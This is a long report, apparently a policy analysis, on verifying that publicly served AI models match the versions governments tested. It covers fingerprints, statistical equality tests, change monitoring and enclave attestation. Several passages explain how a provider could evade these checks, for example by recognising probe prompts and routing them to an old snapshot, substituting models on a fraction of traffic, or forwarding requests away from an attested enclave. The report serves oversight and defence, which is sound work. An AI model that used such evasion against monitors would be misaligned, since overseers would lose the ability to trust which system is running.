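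The IAEA can only do that if the country lets its inspectors in. In June 2026 its director general told its board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over declared material at the Iranian sites attacked a year earlier, because inspectors had not been back (IAEA (2026)). The material included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes the agency as saying it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's measurements from before the attacks may have been accurate, but it can no longer use them to establish where the uranium is.

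### What a model name refers to

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains a model name, and the developer's system determines what answers it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that most safety claims about models are attached to such names, and that the names are too imprecise to support those claims. Reports on flaws in ordinary software cite an exact version or a hash, so readers can check whether they have the affected copy.

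Ristea and Mavroudis call the step from a name to a particular system "resolution". A resolution *r* maps an identifier *i* to a configuration *s*, or to nothing if the name no longer refers to a system. The configuration is the whole system as served, including the hardware it runs on.

A name has "referential stability" in a context, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if it refers to the same configuration every time anyone uses it there. A name might be stable for a week but not for a year, or for paying customers in the United States but not for everyone. A safety claim is "bound" if the name in it refers to the same configuration throughout the context where people want to use the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound".

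A claim about a model can be true even if it isn't tied to a specific version. Suppose testers find in March that a model refuses to write programs for breaking into computers, and the developer retrains it in April under the same name. The finding is still correct for the March version, but a hospital that starts using the model in June can't tell whether the finding covers the version it is getting.

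One of their examples closely resembles the access agreements. An auditor examines a model through a private interface before release and certifies that it meets some standard. After the launch, the auditor wants to know whether the public model is the one it examined, and when that stops being true. If the reference is stable, the auditor keeps the certificate in force until the model changes and then repeats the audit. Otherwise, the auditor must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the model as possibly uncertified. CAISI and AISI have an extra difficulty, because the variant they test may deliberately differ from the product.

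The link can break even when the developer is honest. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the same general name throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not tell whether their results still applied. Late that year, xAI's Grok was reported to be able to produce sexualised images of minors, and regulators in several places took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Developers also test changes on some users first, or run different settings in different countries, so two people can get different systems under the same name at the same time.

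### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI's older API can return a short string with each answer, called the system fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. If the fingerprint identified one model the way a tag identifies one missile, a tester could record it in March and check for it in June.

Ristea and Mavroudis tried it on six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100, always from one American account and with settings that reduce the randomness of the answers. They collected 11,600 observations for each name, or 69,600 in all. Four of the names contained a date, which OpenAI uses to label versions that are supposed to stay fixed.

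| Model requested | Date in the name | Share of answers with the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 19% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 15% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10% | 129 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7% | 223 |

Only the time changed on the researchers' side, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's. The serving setup was evidently changing constantly, even for models with dated names. A tester who recorded one fingerprint in March and another in June would therefore have learned almost nothing from the difference, because another request a minute later might have returned a third.

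The results show that the fingerprint cannot serve as a tag, but not that the weights changed. New serving software or a different type of chip could also alter the fingerprint, and OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into it. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. By their own definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and two servers with different chips may give answers that are the same for practical purposes.

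The fingerprint does seem to contain some information about the snapshot. No two of the four dated model names shared a fingerprint. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version at the time. If OpenAI published which fingerprints belonged to which snapshot, a tester could make some use of them, but would have to trust OpenAI to report them honestly. However, OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer API does not return it.

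### What nine providers publish

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked in companies' publications for the missing link between the tested and the deployed model. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users and that no public notice ties to a named version and date. A new filter can be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

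Two researchers examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models, often from several developers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). One researcher answered 29 questions about each developer from its public documents and ordinary API access, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average score was 44% of the available points, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest.

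The part of the study that bears most directly on access agreements is a test of the chain of custody. For each developer, Abraham and Bucknall took the latest public safety evaluation and asked three things:

- Did it name a unique identifier for the version that the developer had evaluated?
- Could users still reach that version through the API?
- Did it describe the methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation?

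They counted the chain as established only if all three answers were yes, and found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

Only Anthropic named the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Anthropic's recent model names refer to fixed versions, and it stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, though it means that a particular score may come from a model no customer has used.

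None of the nine companies, including Anthropic, gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering an API request is the one that was evaluated. The API may return a precise version name, but that name is the company's claim about which model it is running.

The link can break even when a company publishes a great deal, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Its forty-page system card reported detailed safety scores for several variants under the labels "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which refer to families of models. Through the API, however, customers could request a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card did not match the labels to the dates, so an auditor with both the card and API access could not tell which snapshot the scores came from. OpenAI's usage policies did not help, because they applied to the whole service rather than to a particular version.

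Companies were generally open about the fact that a model name can point to different models over time. DeepSeek's public release notes show that the name deepseek-chat pointed to a series of different models over ten releases in nineteen months. Anthropic and Google both document that some of their short names switch to newer versions. Models are harder to track in chatbots than in APIs, because none of the seven companies in the sample that run both disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used.

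The link can also break when a hosting service runs the model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a government that tested the safeguards on one could not assume they worked the same way on the other. Hosts may also quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and this can affect its answers. Together AI published the precision it used for each model, but the other six hosts did not.

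Replicate had the best system that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and return to the same version later. This shows that such labels are practical for a commercial service, although Replicate's hosting business is much simpler than running ChatGPT. A remote user must still trust Replicate to run the package that the hash identifies. Removing the need for that trust requires another measure, such as attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it loaded.

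Abraham and Bucknall measured only what the public can see, and they caution that a low score is not evidence of deceit. CAISI and AISI may know much more, since a developer could privately give them the hash of every snapshot, a log of changes and contact details for the engineer in charge. The study also draws on documents from about May 2026 or earlier, and practices may have improved since. But even if a government can reliably link the model it tested to the product, it has no public evidence to convince anyone else. Outsiders may find it hard to gather their own evidence, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

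### Matching weights and matching configuration

The tested and deployed models can be "the same" in two senses, which the public descriptions of the access agreements do not distinguish. Testers who want to know what a model could do in the worst case need to know that the variant they tested has the same underlying weights as the product. To find out whether the product's safeguards work, they need to test the same served configuration, including the filters, system prompt and routing.

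Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model, with Fable intended for general use and given extra safeguards. A test of how well Mythos can find software flaws is therefore good evidence of Fable's underlying ability, provided Anthropic is right that they share a model, but it is very poor evidence of whether a Fable customer can use that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next version.

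Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 behaved badly, for example by deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but it would not work for a test of refusals. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, requests to Fable 5 pass through filters that look for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter is triggered, Fable can refuse or hand the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a message about the switch. A tester who missed the message could record Opus's failure as Fable's.

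The safeguards on Fable 5 also changed almost at once. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had planned to limit the model's help with building advanced AI without telling the user, either by altering the request or by steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs). After a strong public reaction, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Neither approach requires a new weights file, so an inspector who compared hashes of the weights on the first and third days could have found that they matched, even though the product handled the same request differently.

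A hash comparison can also fail by showing a mismatch when the developer has been honest. If a safeguards-removed variant is just the product with its filters turned off, the two weights files should be identical, and comparing their hashes is enough. But developers also train models to refuse, and that training is stored in the weights. If the developer made the variant by leaving out or reversing this training, the hashes will differ. Testers cannot tell from the mismatch whether the difference is small and harmless or the variant is a much weaker model. They would need to know which earlier snapshot both versions came from and what training each received afterwards.

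Abraham and Bucknall sort changes made after release into those that affect the model, the surrounding system, and the surface through which people use it. The table follows the same order and adds how each change could affect the two kinds of finding.

| What changes | Finding about what the model can do | Finding about whether its safeguards work |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | May no longer hold, since the model can gain or lose skills | May no longer hold |
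| Quantization | Probably still roughly right, but worth checking | May no longer hold if refusals become less reliable |
| System prompt or filters | Still holds for the underlying model | No longer reliable |
| Tools, search, or computing time per answer | May be too low if the product now has more of them | May no longer hold, since new tools can open new ways to do harm |
| Routing to another model | Still holds for the tested model, but does not cover the one that answers | No longer reliable |
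| Chatbot in place of API | Usually still holds if the weights and tools are the same | Needs a separate test |
| Chips or serving software | Usually still holds | Usually still holds, unless the change affects answers or filters |

The row on tools describes an exception to the rule that capability tests need only matching weights. A model that cannot break into a network by answering questions may be able to do so if the developer lets it run programs for several hours. Testers without those tools would underestimate the product's capabilities even with the right weights.

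The table also suggests which changes a government most needs to know about. If the developer only adjusts a filter, CAISI can keep its results on what the underlying model can do and repeat the safeguard tests. If the developer trains the model further, both sets of results are in doubt. Repeating every test whenever the fingerprint changes would overwhelm a 30-person office, so the agreements need a rule for when to test again. Testing again only when the developer changes the product's name would miss most of the changes in the table.

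Repeating a test may require the old snapshot as well as the new one. If a model suddenly does better at hacking, testers will want to run the same test on the earlier version to find out whether the model has improved or their methods have. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a median of about 16 months between release and retirement for 22 models that three providers retired. The sample is small, and the retirement date can depend on the host. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, disappeared from Anthropic's own services in February 2026 but stayed on Google's cloud for longer. A developer may still have a retired model's weights and could let government testers use it, but the developer decides unless the agreement provides otherwise. The IAEA is in a similar position when a seal is broken, because it can resolve the problem only if the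 country lets it measure the material again.

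## Can outside queries reveal that a model has been changed?

A government that can't rely on a label to identify the model behind a publicly available service can still test how the service behaves. While it has access to the model before launch, it sends a private set of prompts and stores the answers. After launch, it sends the same prompts to the service and tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Researchers call this behavioural fingerprinting, or model equality testing when the aim is only to decide whether two systems are the same.

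The comparison is difficult because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but differences in chips and serving software still affect the result. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the answers never matched exactly. Testers therefore have to compare answers statistically.

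### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the test that later studies usually use as a baseline. The test needs only text from the provider, but the tester must also have sample answers from the correct model, generated with the same settings.

The tester first measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

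D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

where S(P,P) is the average similarity between two stored answers, S(Q,Q) the average between two new ones, and S(P,Q) the average between a stored answer and a new one. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose that two stored answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but a stored and a new answer match in only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be close to 12 and D would be close to zero.

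To find out whether a D of 6 is larger than chance would explain, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates D again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times to see how large D gets by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ. An unchanged model will then cause a false alarm about 5% of the time.

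Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected quantized or watermarked models 77% of the time (the median across the alterations they tried). It was much weaker at distinguishing full-precision weights from 16-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, they tried it on 31 endpoints (each one model at one host) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Those models and services are now out of date, but the study showed that outsiders could run such checks for less than a dollar each.

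In one experiment, they trained a Llama model further on computer code. The test usually detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text, even when the training was a single pass through 1,000 examples. Government testers can therefore check for changed weights with harmless prompts and keep their classified questions away from the public service. But harmless prompts would not reveal a new filter that reacts only to questions about hacking.

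### Ranking each answer against the original model

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the public service each question only once. The tester needs a running copy of the right model, with access to the probabilities it gives each token, and uses it to produce 100 answers to each question.

The copy then scores all 101 answers. At each position, it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer. The score is zero if every token is the copy's top-ranked one, and it rises as the tokens get less likely. The tester records the fraction r of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the public one, breaking ties at random.

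If the public service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 questions the values should spread out evenly. If the service runs a cruder copy, its answers may look slightly odd to the original and too many of the values will be close to 1. To measure the unevenness, the tester sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

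ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

which adds up the squared gaps between the sorted values and the places where evenly spaced values would be. A large total means that the models probably differ.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Gao's while varying the share of requests that went to an altered model. Averaged over all shares from zero to 100%, their test detected copies quantized to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time across three models, compared with 21% to 63% for Gao's. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of two of the models. Both were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

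The rank test is also less likely than Gao's test to raise an alarm over trivial differences. When one host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place, Gao's test raised an alarm in every trial. The alarm rate fell to 21% once the researchers put the space back.

Both tests check only whether the answers fit the right overall pattern, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. A tester with a copy of the model could check individual answers more closely, but only if the provider shared the random seed behind each one.

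### Cheap monitoring

A government that relies on a test result for months needs to repeat the comparison often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap way to do this for services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods, using Gao and colleagues' shuffling procedure.

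They tried it on 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only tiny changes. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.915 and Gao's test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with Gao's.

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Ristea and Mavroudis studied that version the following spring, it returned 129 different system fingerprints. The two periods don't overlap, and Chauvin and colleagues flagged only large shifts, but the contrast suggests that many fingerprint changes make little difference to the answers.

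Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, returned log probabilities, and a provider can stop offering them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model might begin its answer with "The" about half the time and "A" the other half. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then begins with only one of the two words.

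The researchers take three answers to each of five such prompts. An unchanged model gives the same token all three times on about one prompt in four, but does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while Gao's test cost $67 to reach 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

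Such monitoring is useful even if the developer is honest, because the developer may not know that anything is wrong. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went unnoticed for weeks.

Frequent checks produce many false alarms unless the threshold is strict. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each model. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, so it makes sense to use these tests to decide when to ask the developer what changed and when to run the expensive tests again.

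### False accusations after authorised changes

Developers are entitled to change many settings, and a tester who compares answers with only one reference configuration may mistake such a change for a different model. In *CertClaim* (November 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run programs for a user. They served the genuine Qwen3.5-27B model in nine configurations. When they switched off its step-by-step reasoning, both Gao's and Zhu's tests rejected it every time.

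The answers really had changed, so collecting more of them led to more false accusations. When the paper's own measures of how an agent works were compared only with the default configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% with one batch of tasks to 37% with four.

A more tolerant test doesn't solve the problem. Three authorised configurations differed from the default by 4.6 to 13.5 on the scale used, while three altered versions of the weights, including a 4-bit copy and a version with its refusals removed, differed by only 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept the authorised configurations also accepted all three altered versions, including the one without refusals, which a government would want to catch.

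The CertClaim test starts with a list of the configurations that the provider may use. The tester collects reference results from the claimed model in each one, compares the public service with all of them, and rejects the provider's claim only if none fits. A configuration fits if the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed is above 5% under that configuration. The same configuration has to fit all the evidence, because otherwise a substitute could pass one check by resembling the model with reasoning on and another by resembling it with reasoning off.

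Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. The rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with the 5% target in all 18, and average accuracy was 0.992. None of the six older methods met the target in every combination, and none had an average accuracy above 0.77. Gao's test met the target in one of the 18 combinations, and Zhu's in none of the 13 where it could be used. CertClaim did worst at detecting merged models, whose weights blend those of the claimed model and a close relative.

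The list is a declaration in the arms control sense, and the access agreements could include one too. Before launch, a developer would declare its reasoning modes, system prompts and levels of precision, and the government would record the model's answers in each configuration. The developer would have some reason to make the list long, because each extra configuration adds another set of answers that a substituted model might match.

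### When only some requests go to a different model

A provider can try to hide a substitution by sending only a small share of requests to the substitute. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, Gao's test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unchanged model. CertClaim did better, detecting at least 71% of services that sent roughly a quarter of their traffic to a substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a 2026 study of intermediaries that pass requests on to AI models, also tries to estimate the substitute's share of the traffic.

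Suppose 1% of requests, chosen at random, go to an altered model. In the best case, the tester can recognise every answer that model gives. The chance that n queries all miss it is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299, so the tester needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. If only a tenth of the altered answers are recognisable, the chance of catching one drops to 0.1% per query and the tester needs about 3,000 queries.

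A single answer from a changed model is seldom that easy to recognise. It would be clear if the answer contained a fact that could not have been in the tested snapshot's training data. With weaker signs, some answers from the tested snapshot will look suspicious too. If one in 1,000 does, 3,000 queries will produce about three false alarms, along with about three answers that did come from a changed model.

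The calculation also assumes that the provider picks requests at random. If it sends only business customers, or only users in one country, to the altered model, a tester with an ordinary American account could ask a million questions without reaching it.

### Why the queries must look ordinary

Volkswagen put software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

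The regulators' own laboratory checks had not revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a nonprofit, measured emissions on the road, where the software behaved as it did in ordinary driving. Their results raised suspicion but did not explain the cause. According to the California Air Resources Board's statement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the regulators demanded an explanation. Chauvin and colleagues had less success when they asked AI companies about suspected changes in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

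The equivalent of a road test for an AI service is a prompt that could have come from any customer. The table shows how well the main tests meet this requirement.

| Test | What the tester sends | What the tester needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Wikipedia fragments to continue, about ten times each | Sample answers from the right model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Real users' questions, once each | A running copy of the right model |
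| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | The letter "x", over and over | Log probabilities recorded earlier |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Very short random prompts, repeated | First tokens recorded earlier |
| Lu and colleagues | Coding tasks and some separate probes | Results from the right model in every authorised configuration |

The cheapest tests are also the easiest for a provider to detect. A provider could send every request consisting of the letter "x" to an old copy of the model and serve everyone else a different one. Zhu and colleagues use questions that look much more like ordinary requests, but they did not try their test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

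Lu and colleagues measured how recognisable their own tasks were. A simple text classifier given ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of the audits built from invented tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real problems in public software projects, which is about the rate at which it mistakenly flagged ordinary requests. If the provider recognised half of the separate probes and had the right model answer that half, the detection rate for the 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%.

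Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and usage patterns behind the queries. They also recommend dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the tester changes over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the provider has probably tuned its system to the public prompts.

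A provider that also identifies the private prompts can still evade detection by returning the answers the tester expects. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method works reliably against a determined adversary. Outside queries are good at finding accidental changes and careless substitutions, but failing to find a change is weak evidence against deception.

### What a government can add

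Outside researchers can rarely get trustworthy reference answers for a closed model. Lu and colleagues collected theirs through a commercial gateway to the models, which is enough to check whether a reseller is cheating. But if the developer had already changed the model, the reference answers would have changed too. CAISI and AISI can record answers from the snapshot they test before anyone else uses it.

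If the testers record answers only from a variant with its safeguards removed, an honest launch could look like a substitution, so they should also record answers from the final snapshot as the developer intends to serve it. Recorded answers are not enough for Zhu's test, because the original model has to score every new answer. The government would need its own copy of the weights or continued access to the old snapshot.

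Keeping the prompts private is hard if the testers reached the model through the developer's servers, because the developer could have saved every prompt they sent. After the launch, its software could detect exact copies of those prompts and send them to the old snapshot. Making the prompts look like ordinary questions wouldn't help, because the developer would already have the list.

The government could avoid this by reversing the order. It would write new prompts after the launch, send them to the public service through ordinary accounts, and then run them on the archived snapshot. When the public service answered, the developer would have no list to check incoming prompts against. To cheat, it would have to falsify the archived snapshot's answers as well, which is possible if the snapshot runs on the developer's own computers.

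## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove which model is running?

To rule out falsified answers, a government needs evidence the developer can't fake. A chip can sign a record of what it loaded, a mathematical proof can show which model produced an answer, or a trusted computer can repeat the developer's calculation. Each method works only if the developer has committed in advance to a specific model.

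### Committing to a model

Suppose a developer gives CAISI access to a model in May and plans to release it in June. Before the tests begin, the developer hashes the weights, the serving code, the system prompts and the filters separately, and then hashes the four results together:

hᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ partᵢ)

C = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, and each s is a random number that only the developer and its chosen verifiers know. If these numbers weren't included, an outsider could guess a short system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched. The result, C, is called a commitment. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, it is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the model. The developer can't later pass off another configuration as the committed one unless it has found two configurations with the same hash, which would take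 about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Hashing the parts separately shows testers which one has changed. A new filter, for example, leaves the hash of the weights as it was.

CAISI then tests the model that the hashes identify. If it has its own copy of the weights, it can hash the file itself. If the model stays on the developer's machines, CAISI needs other evidence that the right file is loaded.

The commitment and a record of the test go into a transparency log, a list that its operator can extend but can't edit without detection. Web browsers rely on similar logs to catch forged website certificates. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To show that a commitment is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies 20 hashes (640 bytes), from which anyone can recalculate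 the root. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also check that the operator has only added entries since.

A dishonest operator could show one log to the government and another to the public, so several independent organisations should store the roots and compare them. Even then, a developer could commit to a weak model in May with no intention of releasing it, and nobody would find out without knowing which model the public servers load in June.

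### What an enclave signs

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts its memory, which is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there, even with full control of the operating system.

As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a chain:

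m(new) = H(m(old) ‖ H(component))

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The processor signs it with a secret key held in the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The signed statement is an attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the person who receives it:

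- The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The measurement must match a list of software that the verifier has approved.
- The statement must include a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that the owner can't replay an old attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that uses enclaves for both the test and the release. For the test, the enclave first starts and attests to its software. The developer encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring program. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the measurements. It outputs a single score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the scoring program and the questions. This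 output goes into the log.

At release, a new enclave downloads that record before it loads the model. The weights are too large to be part of the start-up software, so the software loads and hashes them afterwards. If the hash doesn't match the tested model's, the enclave stops. If it matches, the enclave answers users and attaches to each answer an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score. A user who checks the attestation against the log knows that the tested model wrote the answer.

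Hashing a model's weights inside a secure enclave can show which model is running only if the enclave's software really uses those weights. A dishonest developer could write software that hashes the tested model but forwards every question to a different model on another machine. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose publishing the software and its build instructions, so that anyone can inspect it, build it and get the same measurement.

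Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the graphics chip, $2.61 on a general-purpose processor, and $5.80 on the same kind of processor with an enclave. Moving from the graphics chip to the processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave roughly doubled it again. They expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

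This design works well for tests with a fixed set of questions and one final score. But government testers often need to explore a model or train it further. Scher and Thiergart warn that this would make it much harder for both sides to agree on what code the enclave may run and what testers may see.

The table follows the protocol from the commitment to the final comparison.

| Step | What it produces | Whom or what the government must trust |
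|---|---|---|
| The developer commits | Hashes of the weights, code, prompts and filters | The hash function |
| The government tests the model | A result tied to those hashes | Its own test, and the chip maker if the test runs in an enclave |
| The log operator records both | An entry that nobody can quietly change | The operator, unless others keep copies of the roots |
| A public server loads the model | A signed measurement | The chip maker, the secrecy of its keys, and whoever guards the machine |
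| A verifier compares the two | A match or a mismatch | The people who inspected and approved the enclave's software |

Ristea and Mavroudis add that the developer must first set up the enclave correctly. After that, attestation would reveal routine updates, different versions for different countries, and a secret change designed to escape detection by outside queries. It would not stop a developer that controls the whole attestation system, including the keys.

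### When a matching hash is not enough

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but the same file can behave differently in new circumstances. An API customer can write a new system prompt or connect the model to tools that the government never tried. If a company lets the model run programs on its internal network, all four hashes will still match the log, even though the model can now do things that no tester saw. The developer can commit to the tools it supplies but not to those its customers add. Bicakci describes a similar limit in grant evaluation, where an attestation can show that the approved model read the unaltered application but not that it made a good decision.

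Routine updates cause the opposite problem, a mismatch when nothing is wrong. A developer that adjusts its filters every week will make 52 commitments in a year, most for configurations that the government has not tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more detailed audit trail, with a cryptographically protected record of each change to a model. It could show whether one model is a slightly modified version of another, while a hash only shows whether the two are identical.

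Compressed models also get new hashes. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by having an enclave load the original model, quantize it, and sign a statement that the file with the new hash came from the file with the original hash. This proves where the copy came from, but someone still has to judge whether it behaves enough like the original. In their prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two also ran with different context sizes.

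The hardest gap to close is servers that produce no attestation. If a developer has 10,000 servers and 9,000 of them prove that they run the tested model, the other 1,000 could be running a different one. Customers' software could reject any answer without a valid attestation, which would make unattested servers useless for serving those customers. Another solution is to encrypt the weights and give the keys only to approved enclaves. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined such a system in June 2025, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A key server would release keys only to machines whose measurements matched, though the two companies called their document "just a sketch".

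Encryption makes it harder to run the tested model outside the enclaves, but it doesn't stop the developer from running a different model that was never encrypted, including one used only internally.

### Who holds the machine and who made the chip

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial enclaves, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false measurement. Cloud companies sell enclaves mainly to protect customers from other people's software and from the cloud companies' own staff. Under an access agreement, the developer or its cloud provider would hold the machines, and the government would rely on the enclave to check what that same company is doing.

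Chip manufacturers don't promise to prevent physical attacks. NVIDIA's paper on its H100 chip lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, according to noze. Scher and Thiergart also point out that AI chips haven't been tested enough in real use for anyone to be confident that they're secure.

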